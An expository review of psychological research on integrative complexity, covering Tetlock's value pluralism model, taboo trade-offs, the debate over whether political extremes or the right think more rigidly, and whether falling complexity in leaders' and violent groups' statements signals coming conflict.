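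A ranking also can't identify a value monist. A man who cares only about equality would still have to rank something second. If he chose freedom, he would get an importance of 17.5 and a closeness of 16, which give the highest possible product, so the equation would predict more complexity from him than from Anna. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's later survey would avoid this mistake because respondents rate each value separately, from −1 for a value they oppose to 7 for one of supreme importance. The monist could give equality a 7 and freedom a 0. Researchers who want to study people with a single overriding value should use ratings, at least alongside the ranks.

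### What the tests found

Tetlock reported his first test of these predictions in 1986. The central finding was that complexity is higher when people face a conflict between two values they consider highly, and about equally, important. Suedfeld's laboratory at UBC has since treated this finding as established.

In *Integrative Complexity of Reasoning*, Koo and Min (2001) tested the model again at Seoul National University. They wrote policy issues that put different pairs of social and political values in conflict, scored people's reasoning about them, and ran a regression with the three terms above. All three predicted complexity, consistent with the model. Being liberal or conservative contributed little after controlling for how much a person's values conflicted on the issue.

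Controlling for value conflict here means fitting the equation with the value terms, then adding ideology to see how much more of the variation in scores it accounts for. Koo and Min's result counts against the idea that conservatives are simpler thinkers whatever the subject. But ideology could add little for two reasons. Liberals and conservatives may differ in complexity because they rank values differently, in which case ideology matters, but through values. Or the two groups may hardly have differed in complexity to begin with. The first possibility would support Tetlock's explanation of political differences, while the second would mean that this sample had almost no difference to explain.

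The replication is useful because it comes from a different country and a different research group. It supports the model's predictions about which people and issues will have higher complexity scores. It gives much weaker support for inferring a person's values from a score, because three terms can each predict complexity and still leave most of the variation unexplained. An essay that scores 2 might come from someone like Ben or Carla, or from a tired person like Anna.

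### Ways of avoiding the comparison

Denial and bolstering are convincing only when one value clearly outranks the other. People who care about both values can still avoid weighing them. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) describes tactics that policymakers use when scarcity forces a choice the public would resent. A health minister who must decide whether to fund a very expensive drug for a few dying children can postpone the decision by commissioning a review, pass it to a committee of experts, or obscure it by promising to "focus resources where they are needed most". She can also treat medicine and money as separate spheres, insisting that doctors never think about cost while the treasury sets a budget that determines whether the drug is funded.

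Priority rules also make it unnecessary to weigh values against each other. If the law gives veterans first claim on government jobs, an official choosing between a veteran and a better-qualified civilian only has to apply the law. The people who wrote the law may have weighed gratitude against efficiency at length, but the official's rejection letter would show no sign of that reasoning.

Such tactics affect scoring, because a speaker who uses them produces a simple text whatever his values are. Fiske and Tetlock think that openly reasoning about a trade-off, which would score high, is likely to be the least effective strategy for anyone who wants to avoid blame or even to keep the peace. If they are right, politicians always have a reason to speak more simply than they think on the issues where their values conflict most.

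People also make trade-offs without describing them, and integrative complexity measures only the trade-offs they put into words. *Coping with trade-offs* (Tetlock, 2000) contrasts two pictures of human judgement. A reader of the psychological literature might conclude that people can't manage trade-offs, because they find them too complicated, stressful and awkward, and fall into contradictions such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Economists see people making trade-offs constantly, whenever they walk down a supermarket aisle, vote or leave a marriage. The two pictures conflict less than they seem to, at least as far as complexity scores go. A shopper who buys cheaper coffee to afford better bread has made a trade-off, but he may have nothing to say about it beyond "that one's too dear".

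### The 1996 revision and the effect of an audience

Tetlock, Peterson and Lerner (1996), in *Revising the value pluralism model of ideological reasoning*, added two conditions to the model. First, if a community holds one of the values sacred, its members are not allowed to trade it against others, so a conflict involving that value need not lead to complex reasoning, even in someone who ranks both values near the top. Second, people reason complexly about a permitted trade-off when they must answer for their decision to an audience that makes them want to be accurate and careful.

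In the revised model, whether accountability makes people reason in more complex ways depends on the audience. A candidate defending a policy to a hall where he knows everyone puts freedom first can please them by bolstering freedom, which takes no complex reasoning. A civil servant who must defend the same policy to a committee with mixed and partly unknown opinions has more reason to think of objections in advance.

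In Koo and Min's second study, people given a role with high accountability reasoned in more complex ways than people in other roles. People who reasoned in more complex ways also negotiated more integrative agreements, which serve the interests of both sides instead of splitting the difference. This fits the idea that seeing how two goals interact helps people find a deal. However, negotiators who stumble on a good deal may also find it easier to explain how the two sides' goals fit together.

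Tetlock's earlier study of American senators used their speeches, and he conceded in 1984 that conservatives might differ from liberals in rhetorical style rather than in how they think. This was one reason he turned to the confidential interviews with British MPs. The same doubt applies to the effect of accountability, since people who expect to be questioned may think more carefully or may only write more defensively.

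The revision makes the model more realistic but harder to refute. Suppose a woman ranks freedom and equality first and second but writes a paragraph that scores 1. A defender of the model can reply that she must have treated one of the values as sacred or lacked the right audience. To rule out this reply, researchers have to find out which values people treat as sacred, and fix the audience, before they score any paragraphs.

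### Taboo trade-offs

Fiske and Tetlock define a taboo trade-off as an explicit comparison or transaction that violates people's deep intuitions about the integrity of certain relationships and the values that come from them. The standard example is asking someone to put a price on his child, his friendships or his loyalty to his country. People find such questions offensive as well as difficult.

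Fiske and Tetlock separate two reasons people refuse to compare values. The first, cognitive incommensurability, comes from lack of practice. Someone who has never had to trade an hour of silence for a view of the sea doesn't know how much of one is worth how much of the other, and experience could reduce this difficulty. The second, constitutive incommensurability, comes from the belief that putting a value into such a calculation damages it. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom they quote, thought it "impoverishing to compare the value of a marriage with an increase in salary". On this view, a man who works out what sum would make him give up a friend has already shown that he isn't much of a friend, however large the sum.

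This goes further than Berlin, who denied that a single scale could measure liberty and equality but still expected societies to make trade-offs between them. Someone who finds such trade-offs corrupt may hold several values and still reject every trade-off between them. Some abolitionists, for example, refused to weigh a slave's freedom against the peace of the Union.

Fiske's relational theory offers one explanation of why people accept some comparisons and not others. He argues that people organise their relationships using four basic models. In communal sharing, members of a group share something without keeping count, as a family shares food. Authority ranking puts people or goods in order of precedence. Equality matching calls for even exchange, such as taking turns or returning a favour. Market pricing uses prices and ratios. People can usually make trade-offs within one of these models,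 but no higher scheme governs choices between models.

On this theory, a trade-off becomes taboo when someone uses one model's terms to value something that belongs to another. Fiske and Tetlock expect people to be angriest when somebody applies market pricing to a communal relationship, for instance by paying his mother for Sunday lunch. The reverse bothers people less, and a shopkeeper who gives a neighbour free bread may even seem kind. Cultures also apply the models differently, so the same exchange may be routine in one society and taboo in another.

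Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested such reactions in five studies. They define a sacred value as one that a community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary, secular values. In the first two experiments, when trade-offs put a price on sacred values, people responded with moral outrage (harsh judgement, anger and a wish to act against the offender) and moral cleansing (acting to reaffirm their own commitment to the value).

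The cleansing is more telling than the outrage. Outrage alone could be a way of impressing others, but cleansing suggests that exposure to the trade-off also makes people uneasy about their own standing. The third and fourth experiments extended the taboo from prices to evidence. They looked at base rates, which are general statistics about a group, such as how often its members default on loans. Base rates are forbidden where people think it wrong to judge an individual by them, however accurate they are. Racial egalitarians were the least likely to use forbidden base rates, and the angriest at people who did.

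The original regression makes wrong predictions about sacred values. For example, a taxpayer might rank family security first and a comfortable life second. If he is asked whether a hospital should stop treating a child when the treatment costs too much, those two values conflict. Their product of importance and closeness is the highest possible, so the regression predicts a complex answer. He would probably say "You can't put a price on a child", which scores 1. His refusal, wise or foolish, would get the same score as Ben's indifference to equality.

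### Do the values cause the complexity?

Most of the evidence for the model consists of correlations between how people rank values and how they write, so the causation could run the other way. A person who habitually looks for the other side of an argument may come to see merit in both freedom and equality, and so rank them close together. Writing about an issue could also change the ranking. Rokeach and Schwartz thought a person's order of values was fairly stable, but the psychologists Seligman and Katz argued in 1996 that people rearrange it from issue to issue. Someone may put the sanctity of life first when opposing the death penalty and freedom of choice first when supporting abortion. If so, a ranking that researchers collect after the writing may be a product of the reasoning it is supposed to explain, and one they collect beforehand may not be the one people use when they write.

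Education, verbal skill or an interest in politics might also affect both how people rank their values and how they write. Controlling for liberalism and conservatism does not account for these factors.

Comparing the same people across issues would address most of the alternative explanations. Suppose Anna ranks freedom 2nd, equality 3rd and national security 16th, while Ben ranks freedom 2nd, national security 3rd and equality 17th. The model implies that Anna should write more complexly than Ben about private schools and less complexly about police surveillance. If Anna has greater verbal skill, that could explain a lead on both issues but not a reversal. A sample with many such reversals would be much better evidence for the model than an overall correlation. It still wouldn't exclude the possibility that people read more about issues on which their values conflict, but the conflict would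 then be at least an indirect cause.

An experiment would have to change how important a value is to people, or how much an issue engages it. It would be easy to describe the same policy to one group as a matter of freedom and to another as a matter of freedom and equality, but this would prove little, because people tend to write about whatever the question mentions. It would be better to keep the question the same and change how people rank their values, which researchers have tried to do by having people analyse why a particular value matters. In a group that ranks freedom high, half could do this for equality and half for an unrelated value before everyone wrote about private schools. Even then, the exercise would give the first half arguments about equality that they could repeat.

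UBC's laboratory describes a study that extends the idea from values to goals. Participants respond to scenarios, one of them about running an environmental group, in which they pursue two or more goals of high and roughly equal importance. The researchers can therefore create the conflict themselves instead of finding people who already have one. However, a participant who imagines caring about two goals may not reason like someone who really cares about both.

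The choice of outcome matters as much as the design. A writer scores 3 by recognising two legitimate considerations, and someone who values both freedom and equality highly would probably mention both when discussing an issue that involves them. If the link between values and complexity came entirely from paragraphs moving from 1 to 3, it would show little more than that people write about what they care about. Tetlock makes the stronger claim that people who can't dismiss either value will work out how to reconcile them, which predicts more paragraphs scoring 4 or above. Since most paragraphs score 3 or below, testing this would need a large sample and a separate count of the high scores, which an average would hide.

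## Do people at the political extremes reason more simply?

Researchers have mostly argued over three answers. According to the rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis, conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, and extreme conservatives are the most rigid. According to the rigidity-of-extremes hypothesis, people at both ends of the political spectrum think the most rigidly. The symmetry hypothesis is that liberals and conservatives are about equally rigid, though perhaps on different subjects.

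Rigidity here means slowness to change a belief or a rule when the evidence or the task changes. It differs from simple reasoning, since a Marxist could write a complex essay defending beliefs that no evidence would change. But psychologists have often treated the two as signs of one style of thinking, and they have used both to test the three hypotheses.

The idea of a rigid right comes from *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), which proposed that some people adopt extreme conservative opinions to cope with conflicts left over from childhood, and so feel threatened by anything ambiguous. Critics soon replied that this ignored authoritarians on the left. Symmetry theorists argue that belonging to a group mattered so much for survival during human evolution that members of every group learned to resist information that might set them against it.

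Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, point out that the rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis and the symmetry thesis contradict each other, while rigidity-of-extremes is compatible with either. Both ends could be rigid, for instance, with the right somewhat more so. A less popular view reverses the rigidity-of-extremes hypothesis. The psychologist Jim Sidanius argued in the 1980s that strong partisans think about politics in more complex ways because they follow it closely, while moderates tend to adopt the opinions of the people around them.

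### Senators and members of Parliament

Tetlock's value pluralism model predicts that reasoning is most complex a little to the left of centre, where people care about freedom and equality almost equally, and becomes simpler towards both extremes. In a 1983 study of the United States Senate, he scored the complexity of speeches by senators whose voting records in the 94th Congress were extremely liberal, moderate or extremely conservative. The extreme conservatives made simpler statements than the other two groups, even after he controlled for party, education, age, years of service and the kinds of issue discussed. But the Senate had no socialists or communists, so the study couldn't test the prediction for the far left, as a supporter of the rigidity-of-extremes hypothesis could point out.

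The House of Commons did have a far left. In 1967 the political scientist Robert Putnam and two assistants interviewed 93 MPs from a random sample of 110. The interviews lasted 75 minutes on average and covered each MP's career, two current policy issues, the nature of democracy and the kind of society the MP hoped for. Putnam promised confidentiality, and some MPs felt free enough to criticise their own party and themselves. Tetlock later randomly selected ten paragraphs from each of 89 transcripts. Three scorers, who did not know who was speaking or what the hypotheses were, rated the paragraphs for integrative complexity, and their scores correlated at .84 on average.

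Tetlock sorted the MPs by party and by their answers about the state's role in the economy. Extreme socialists wanted the state to control all major industries, and extreme conservatives wanted it to withdraw almost entirely.

| Group | Number of MPs | Mean complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme socialists | 12 | 2.17 |
| Moderate socialists | 41 | 3.07 |
| Moderate conservatives | 24 | 2.65 |
| Extreme conservatives | 12 | 1.97 |

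Each moderate group scored higher than both extreme groups, and the two extreme groups didn't differ significantly. The rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis can't explain why extreme socialists scored so far below moderate ones. The rigidity-of-extremes hypothesis explains that gap, but not why moderate socialists scored above moderate conservatives. The value pluralism model predicted both results. It made no clear prediction about how extreme socialists would compare with moderate conservatives, because nobody had measured how strongly each group favored one value over the other.

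MPs who reasoned more complexly were also more tolerant of opposing opinions (a correlation of .52) and saw less difference between the two parties. The order of the groups stayed essentially the same after controlling for these attitudes, or for age and education.

The differences are very large. Tetlock's figures imply that the four-way grouping accounts for about half of the variation in the MPs' average scores. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen moderate socialist would outscore a randomly chosen extreme socialist about 93% of the time.

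Differences this large are somewhat suspect, because each extreme group had only 12 members and both the political labels and the complexity scores came from the same interviews. Suppose two Labour MPs both want much more public ownership. One says, "The state should run the lot." The other says the state should run steel and the railways, and more if it can find the managers. A rater is more likely to call the first MP extreme, and the same bluntness would also give him a low complexity score. Voting records or membership of a party faction would have measured ideology more independently.

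### Winning and losing

Labour governed Britain in 1967, so the moderate socialists may have scored highest because their party was in power. Earlier studies of American presidents and senators had found that politicians make simpler public statements when in opposition than when making policy. Politicians in opposition can attack without having to justify unpopular compromises, as a government must.

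Tetlock doubted that this explained his results, partly because the interviews were private. He also pointed out that moderate conservatives, who were in opposition, outscored extreme socialists, who belonged to the governing party. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because an MP on the far left of a governing party may spend much of his time attacking his own ministers, as an opposition member would.

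The United States Supreme Court allows a better test of the status explanation, because the same justice can be in the majority in one case and in dissent in the next. The psychologist Deborah Gruenfeld scored the Court's opinions in a 1995 study and found that justices wrote more complexly for a majority than in dissent, whether their views were liberal or conservative. A likely reason is that a justice writing for a majority has to keep the votes of colleagues who may agree for different reasons and consider how lower courts will apply the ruling, while a dissenter can say what he thinks.

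If status matters this much, a study that finds liberals more complex than conservatives may only reflect that liberals held power at the time. People at the extremes are nearly always in the minority in a democracy, so they would tend to score low even if they thought exactly as moderates do. Comparing extremists with moderates at one moment therefore can't show whether extreme views or minority status explains the difference. Researchers would have to follow the same extreme politicians over time and check whether their complexity rose after they gained power.

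### Different topics and different audiences

Tetlock warned against assuming that one ideological group always reasons more complexly than another. He expected conservatives to reason more complexly when freedom clashed with national security, as it does over compulsory military service, and social democrats to do so when equality clashed with economic growth.

Lucian Conway, one of AutoIC's developers, and his colleagues compared how simply conservatives and liberals think in a 2016 paper, which he describes in the In-Mind article *Are conservatives really simple-minded?* The paper's four studies covered more than 2,500 participants and over 40 topics, from abortion, socialism and climate change to bingo and roller coasters. The team measured dogmatism with questionnaires and scored written answers for integrative complexity. Conservatives thought more simply on some topics and liberals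 on others. Across all topics, the two groups were about equal.

Conway's integrative complexity studies had more than 2,000 participants, many more than the studies behind the older consensus. The best-known review of the evidence for conservative rigidity, from 2003, drew on complexity studies with only 307 in total, mostly politicians and other members of elites.

But an overall average depends on which topics the researchers chose. More questions on religion, where conservatives may hold more rigid views, will make conservatives look simpler, and more questions on the environment may do the same to liberals. No list of topics is neutral, and including bingo gives less weight to the political topics on which the groups may differ. Conway compared liberals with conservatives. That comparison tests the rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis directly, but it is much weaker evidence on whether extremists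 reason more simply than moderates, because both ends could be simpler than the centre while left and right had the same average.

Conway also looked for political bias among his own scorers. All eight who answered his questions were more liberal than conservative. The most liberal of them gave higher scores to liberal politicians than the more moderate scorers did, although nobody had told them who wrote the paragraphs. The effect was tiny, and Conway says it couldn't account for the earlier findings about conservatives.

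Conway acknowledges contrary evidence, including his own studies of American presidents and of the 2008 presidential campaign, in which conservatives did speak more simply. Part of the conflict may come from mixing politicians with everybody else. In 2019 Conway and Shannon Houck published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They found that conservative politicians used simpler rhetoric than liberal politicians, but conservative citizens did not use simpler rhetoric than liberal ones.

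Houck and Conway explain this as strategy. Politicians choose their words to win support, and conservative politicians may have learned that their voters reward plain speaking. If so, a conservative senator's simple speech is better evidence of what his audience likes than of how he thinks. The pattern could also arise because the people who stand for office are not typical of those who vote for them, or because politicians mostly speak about contested policy, while researchers have asked citizens about many subjects. The strategic explanation also fits Tetlock's senators better than his MPs, who gave confidential interviews and so had little reason to appeal to voters.

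### Cards, words and bricks

Because of these doubts about texts, some psychologists have measured rigidity with tasks that have no political content. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a participant matches cards by colour, shape or number, and has to work out the rule from being told whether each answer is right or wrong. Once she has learned to match by colour, for example, the rule changes to shape without warning. A flexible person switches, while a rigid one goes on matching by colour. Another task, the Remote Associates Test, asks for a word that connects three others. *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes* gives the example of "worm", "shelf" and "end", which "book" connects. In a third task, people have two minutes to think of uses for an everyday object, such as a brick.

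The psychologist Leor Zmigrod and her colleagues gave all three tasks to 743 Americans recruited online. In *Précis of "The Cognitive Underpinnings of Ideological Thinking"*, Zmigrod describes an inverted U, in which people with extreme attachments to either the Democrats or the Republicans were less flexible on all three tasks than moderates and people with weak party ties. Self-described independents were also more flexible than supporters of either party, according to the University of Cambridge, where she did the research.

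The result supports the rigidity-of-extremes hypothesis, with two qualifications. First, Zmigrod's team measured partisan intensity partly by asking how much people's personal identity overlapped with a party, which is not the same as distance from the political centre. A loyal Democrat with moderate opinions would count as an intense partisan, while an anarchist who despises both parties might not. Second, careless answers could produce the same result, since people who rush through an online survey may do badly on every test and also click on the ends of every scale. However, carelessness would probably also have lowered scores for other abilities, such as originality and fluency of thought, and Zmigrod's team found no link between those abilities and partisanship.

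Zmigrod's study of Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union found that less flexible people were more nationalistic, authoritarian and conservative, and that people with those views were more likely to support leaving. Her statistical model accounted for 47.6 per cent of the variation in support, but it included nationalism and the other attitudes as well as flexibility test scores. Nationalism alone would probably predict a good deal of that support, so the figure doesn't show how well the test scores would predict it by themselves.

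The direction of causation is also uncertain. In her work on religion, Zmigrod asks whether taking part in an ideological institution makes people less flexible, or whether less flexible people join with more passion. She found that inflexibility was more strongly associated with people's current religious affiliation than with their religious upbringing. This could mean rigid people are more likely to join or stay in a religion, or that years of practice affect adults as much as children.

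In *The Role of Flexibility in the Formation and Maintenance of Extreme Beliefs*, Deverson, Delfabbro and Balzan (2026) reviewed 43 studies and found more agreement that both extremes are inflexible than that only the right is. They also found that researchers use "flexibility" for at least four abilities: switching between rules in neutral tasks, switching between emotional and neutral material, tolerating distress, and revising a belief when evidence contradicts it. Someone might switch rules easily in a card-sorting task and still refuse to reconsider his views on immigration. Many of the studies were weak or only indirectly relevant, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies might suggest.

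### Questionnaires that partly measure politics

The vast majority of the evidence that conservatives are more rigid comes from one-off surveys of adults rather than from tasks, according to *A critical evaluation and research agenda*, a critique of the claim that left and right differ in their basic psychology. Researchers correlate people's reports of their own psychological needs with their reports of their own politics. People who like to agree with strong statements will do so in both questionnaires, which can produce a correlation on its own. People may also describe themselves as decisive because their political side admires decisiveness.

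Some rigidity questionnaires also contain political opinions. Bowes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers often treat dogmatism scales as free of ideology although many of the items are ideological. One such item would be "Young people should respect the traditions of their country." A conservative may agree with it because of his politics, even if he is flexible about everything else.

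A simple calculation shows how much a few such items could matter. Suppose rigidity and conservatism are unrelated, and a researcher writes a ten-item rigidity scale in which eight items measure rigidity perfectly and two mistakenly measure conservatism perfectly. If all the items have the same spread and are summed, the scale will correlate with conservatism at 2/√(8² + 2²), or about .24. Psychologists would normally publish a correlation of that size as a real finding, but here it would come entirely from the two bad items.

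In 2023 a team led by the psychologist Thomas Costello pooled 708 estimates of the link between rigidity and conservatism, from about 188,000 people. Social conservatism, which concerns matters like abortion and traditional morality, was fairly reliably associated with rigidity. The link with economic conservatism was small and inconsistent, and it was not statistically significant outside the United States. The team also found that overlapping content, unrepresentative samples and heavy reliance on Americans had made earlier estimates too large.

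The relation has also changed over time. Acosta and Kemmelmeier (2022), in *The Changing Association Between Political Ideology and Closed-Mindedness*, collected 341 samples from 1948 to 2019 in which people described both their politics and how closed-minded they were. American conservatives described themselves as more closed-minded than liberals did throughout, but the difference shrank from modest in 1948 to very small in 2019. The link with closed-mindedness weakened for social conservatism but not for economic conservatism.

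Acosta and Kemmelmeier suggest that closed-minded people are drawn to whatever is familiar and dominant, and that liberal ideas have become more mainstream in America. This fits evidence from post-communist countries, where the free market was new and unsettling and some forms of closed-mindedness go with left-wing views. Their results are less clear-cut for measures of political attitudes. The link between closed-mindedness and right-wing authoritarianism, which includes deference to authority and hostility to people who break conventions, grew stronger in the United States from 1987 to 2018. Some of that growth may reflect overlap between the measures, since both cover attachment to established ways.

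### A test that opponents designed together

Bowes and colleagues tried to settle the dispute through an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The team included Tetlock, Conway, Costello and Jan-Willem van Prooijen, a prominent defender of the rigidity-of-extremes hypothesis. They listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity, and each member could object to any of them. The only measure left after this process was how far people change a belief when they see evidence about it.

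They then wrote pairs of political claims, one pleasing to the left and one to the right. In one pair, the claims were that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Each participant rated the accuracy of one claim from each pair from 0 to 100, read that researchers at a particular university had found it to be true, and rated it again. Participants whose ratings moved less towards the evidence were scored as more rigid. A pretest on about 2,000 people had helped the team choose balanced claims and universities that both sides trusted about equally.

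Bowes and colleagues preregistered their main analyses and ran two American studies in 2022, with 6,181 people after exclusions. For the second, they recruited extra people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative. Most participants in both studies moved towards the evidence. Liberals raised their ratings by an average of 20.4 points in the first study and 14.7 in the second, while conservatives raised theirs by 17.7 and 12.8. People at both extremes moved less than people in the centre, and those on the far right moved least in 60 per cent of the analyses that found a significant curve.

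The coefficients were about .05 for general and social conservatism and about .07 for extremism. These are slopes on the scale of the ratings, not correlations. With a slope of .05, someone at the conservative end of the 0 to 100 scale would move 5 points less than someone at the liberal end. The team measured extremism as distance from the middle of that scale, which can be at most 50, so a slope of .07 means that someone at either end would move 3.5 points less than someone in the centre. In the second study the slope for conservatism was only .02.

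The team agreed on these figures and on the general pattern, in which centrists were the least rigid and the far right was, if anything, the most rigid. They disagreed about what the pattern meant. A defender of the rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis can point out that the difference went the same way in both studies, even though the claims were chosen to be fair, and that no statistically significant result went the other way. A symmetry theorist can reply that the difference was close to zero and that economic attitudes didn't predict rigidity at all.

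The measure also has problems. A participant who rates a claim at 95 can raise her rating by only 5 points, however open-minded she is. It may also be sensible to keep the same rating after reading one sentence of evidence or, in the second study, a short post on a blog that the researchers had invented. One claim was that Joe Biden is uniquely simple-minded compared with past presidents, and another was the same claim about Donald Trump. A participant who doubts that a university could establish either claim would score as rigid. The researchers suggest that larger differences may appear on narrower topics, such as issues that raise a sharper conflict of values for one party than for the other. They also say that their results may not apply to violent extremists or members of radical groups, whom they didn't study.

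The tiny effects do not directly contradict Tetlock's large ones. He studied how 89 politicians explained their views in conversation, while Bowes and colleagues studied whether thousands of citizens moved a slider. But the contrast makes it risky to generalise from a dozen MPs at each extreme in 1967 to extremists in general.

### Judging one person or one text

Even if Tetlock's results were exactly right, a single paragraph would be a poor guide to its author. The ten paragraph scores of each MP had an internal consistency of .67, which implies that the scores of two random paragraphs by the same MP would correlate at only about .17. The 93-in-100 figure for moderate and extreme socialists relied on averaging ten paragraphs per MP. With one paragraph each, a rough calculation from the same figures gives about 71 in 100. A reader trying to tell which of two MPs was the extremist would do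 better than chance but would often be wrong, and readers rarely have two such texts to compare.

The effects in the adversarial collaboration are far too small for judging individuals. In its first study, a randomly chosen liberal would have moved further towards the evidence than a randomly chosen conservative about 53 times in 100. When Bowes and colleagues pooled the two studies, the difference fell to about .05 of a standard deviation, which would lower that to about 51 times in 100.

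Suppose a city tried to find political extremists by looking for rigid thinkers. Of every 1,000 residents, 50 are at the very ends of the political spectrum and the other 950 are in the centre, which makes the task easier than it would really be. Officials give everyone a belief-updating test like the one Bowes and colleagues used and pick out the 100 most rigid people. If extremists change their beliefs by 4 points less on average than people in the centre, as in the pooled results, and scores have a standard deviation of about 21 points, about seven of those 100 people would be extremists, compared with about five if the officials had picked 100 residents at random.

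## Do violent groups speak more simply, and does a falling score warn of violence?

Members of violent groups rarely take part in research interviews or online experiments, so researchers score what the groups publish, such as speeches, interviews and magazines. They have looked at whether violent groups speak and write more simply than peaceful groups with similar beliefs, and whether a group's score falls shortly before it attacks. These questions need separate evidence, because a group could always score low and still give no warning of an attack.

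### Violent and peaceful groups with similar beliefs

*The language of violence* (Smith, Suedfeld and colleagues, 2008) paired Al Qaeda's central leadership and its branch in the Arabian Peninsula each with a group that worked in the same setting and held similar beliefs but did not carry out terrorist attacks. Comparing Al Qaeda with a moderate political party would reveal little about violence, because the two also differ in ideology, audience and legal position. Both Al Qaeda groups had lower integrative complexity than the groups they were paired with.

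The violent groups referred more to morality, religion and aggression when describing themselves, and condemned their enemies more in religious terms, for instance as infidels. They also wrote more about power, achievement and loyalty within the group. Under Tetlock's value pluralism model, these references to values need not raise complexity, because a writer who thinks that God, morality and the honour of his group all demand the same attack sees no conflict between them. Counting the references can't show how he would choose if they did conflict.

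In 2011 a team led by Lucian Conway scored dialectical and elaborative complexity separately in the texts of two terrorist groups and two peaceful groups with similar ideologies. The terrorist groups wrote more simply throughout, and the gap was clearest in elaborative complexity. This may be surprising, since terrorists seem more likely to ignore their opponents than to explain their own cause badly. One possible reason is that all four groups gave their opponents so little credit that their dialectical scores could hardly differ. Another is that a peaceful group has to win people over by explaining how its programme would work.

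The choice of groups is disputed. Miller (2018), in *Terrorist violence and the enrollment of psychology in predicting Muslim extremism*, examines the project that produced the 2011 study, for which the United States Department of Homeland Security supplied the texts. Miller, a scholar of religion, objects that one of the "nonterrorist" groups was the Movement for Islamic Reform in Arabia (MIRA), a Saudi opposition group. A United Nations committee had listed MIRA in 2005 as an associate of Al Qaeda and the Taliban, and the US Treasury accused it of materially supporting Al Qaeda. Allison Smith, who edited the project's papers, acknowledged this but replied that MIRA had not itself engaged in terrorist violence. If so, the study compared groups that attack with groups that don't, some of which may have approved of the attacks. The gap it measured would then probably be smaller than the gap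 between violent groups and convinced opponents of violence.

The small number of groups is a more serious problem. Hundreds of paragraphs can establish that two groups write differently, but not that violence is the reason. For the same project, James Pennebaker, who developed the word-counting program LIWC, analysed 296 speeches, interviews and articles from four Arabic-speaking extremist groups, two of them violent. He found that each group had a distinctive style. If style had nothing to do with violence, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the violent group scored lower in both pairs. The two violent groups were also branches of one organisation, so they are not fully independent cases. A larger comparison is feasible, since an earlier study of terrorist groups' documents had matched 13 groups with 13 others.

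Scores also vary within a movement. The University of Maryland's *Predicting Terrorist Attacks by Automating Integrative Complexity* (2017) is a white paper that proposes a forecasting system. It cites a 2002 study in which Osama bin Laden scored lower than George W. Bush and Tony Blair, and also lower than other Al Qaeda and Taliban officials. Two jihadist magazines, *Inspire* and *Azan*, scored below other kinds of magazine, but *Inspire* became more complex over time while *Azan* stayed level. A low score for Al Qaeda therefore applies only to a particular speaker, outlet and year.

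### ISIL's decline in complexity

In a study published in 2017, researchers scored the integrative complexity of public statements made from 2004 to 2014 by leading members of Al Qaeda and the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL). ISIL's statements were simpler overall and became simpler over the decade, while Al Qaeda's showed no significant trend. In the same decade, ISIL overtook Al Qaeda, its former parent organization, in recruits, money, arms and territory.

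Simple messages may have helped ISIL grow, because a recruit can repeat a slogan more easily than a trade-off. But the study compares only one growing group with one stable one, and much else changed between 2004 and 2014, including who spoke for ISIL. American forces and Sunni tribal militias had also badly weakened ISIL by 2010, and its collapse and later recovery do not match a steady decline in complexity. Comparing the scores with yearly figures for recruits or territory would be a better test than comparing two ten-year trends.

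ISIL's record nevertheless fits poorly with two explanations of low scores. If threat and exhaustion make a group write simply, ISIL's complexity should have risen with its success. If groups write simply because they are out of power, it should have risen as ISIL began to govern cities. Suedfeld and colleagues report that the revolutionary leaders who kept power and esteem after victory were those who moved from lower to higher complexity. ISIL's complexity fell instead, at least in its public statements, though it may have used a different style for governing than for recruiting.

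### Scores before wars and settlements

The idea of a warning signal comes from research on governments. In 1977 Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock compared what leaders said early in an international crisis with what they said at its climax. Complexity fell in the crises that led to the First World War and the Korean War. It held steady or rose in three crises that leaders settled peacefully: the Franco-German quarrel over Morocco in 1911, the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The peaceful crises involved the same nations and some of the same leaders, so the result does not simply reflect some countries being more warlike than others. Another 1977 study found that the complexity of Israeli and Arab speeches at the United Nations fell markedly in the few months before major wars in the Middle East.

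The five crises fit the theory perfectly, but five is a small sample. If scores had fallen in two of them for reasons unrelated to war, there would still be a one in ten chance that those were the two that ended in war.

Later studies found that leaders' scores sometimes fell without a war following. American and Soviet leaders' scores fell in the months before two crises over Berlin, then rose as the crises went on, and neither crisis ended in fighting. Canadian prime ministers' scores fell when they imposed a decisive, one-sided solution on a domestic controversy. On this evidence, a falling score suggests that a leader is giving up on compromise, which may lead to war, a confrontation or only a new law.

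A 1995 study looked more closely at the Cuban crisis, using documents from Kennedy's inner circle. Complexity rose while his advisers recognised the danger and weighed their options, then fell as the options ran out without a solution. It did not fall for President Kennedy and his brother Robert. They alone in the group knew of a secret agreement to withdraw American missiles from Turkey later in return for the Soviet missiles leaving Cuba, which gave them a way out. An analyst who saw only the fall in the advisers' scores might have wrongly predicted war.

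### Why attackers and targets differ

In crises that escalate step by step, as in 1914, both sides' scores fall. But Suedfeld and Susan Bluck found in 1988 that before surprise attacks, the eventual attacker's complexity consistently dropped while the victim's did not. Researchers have seen this drop before Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and North Korea's invasion of the South, for example.

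The likely reason is that only the attacker knows an attack is coming. A government that has decided to attack no longer has to balance its aims against the other side's, and it is hurrying to prepare. Its victim is still trying to work out what the other side wants and might accept, so a government can't learn that it is in danger by studying its own speeches. When both scores fall, the two sides may each be pushing the other towards war, and when only one falls, that side may have already decided to attack.

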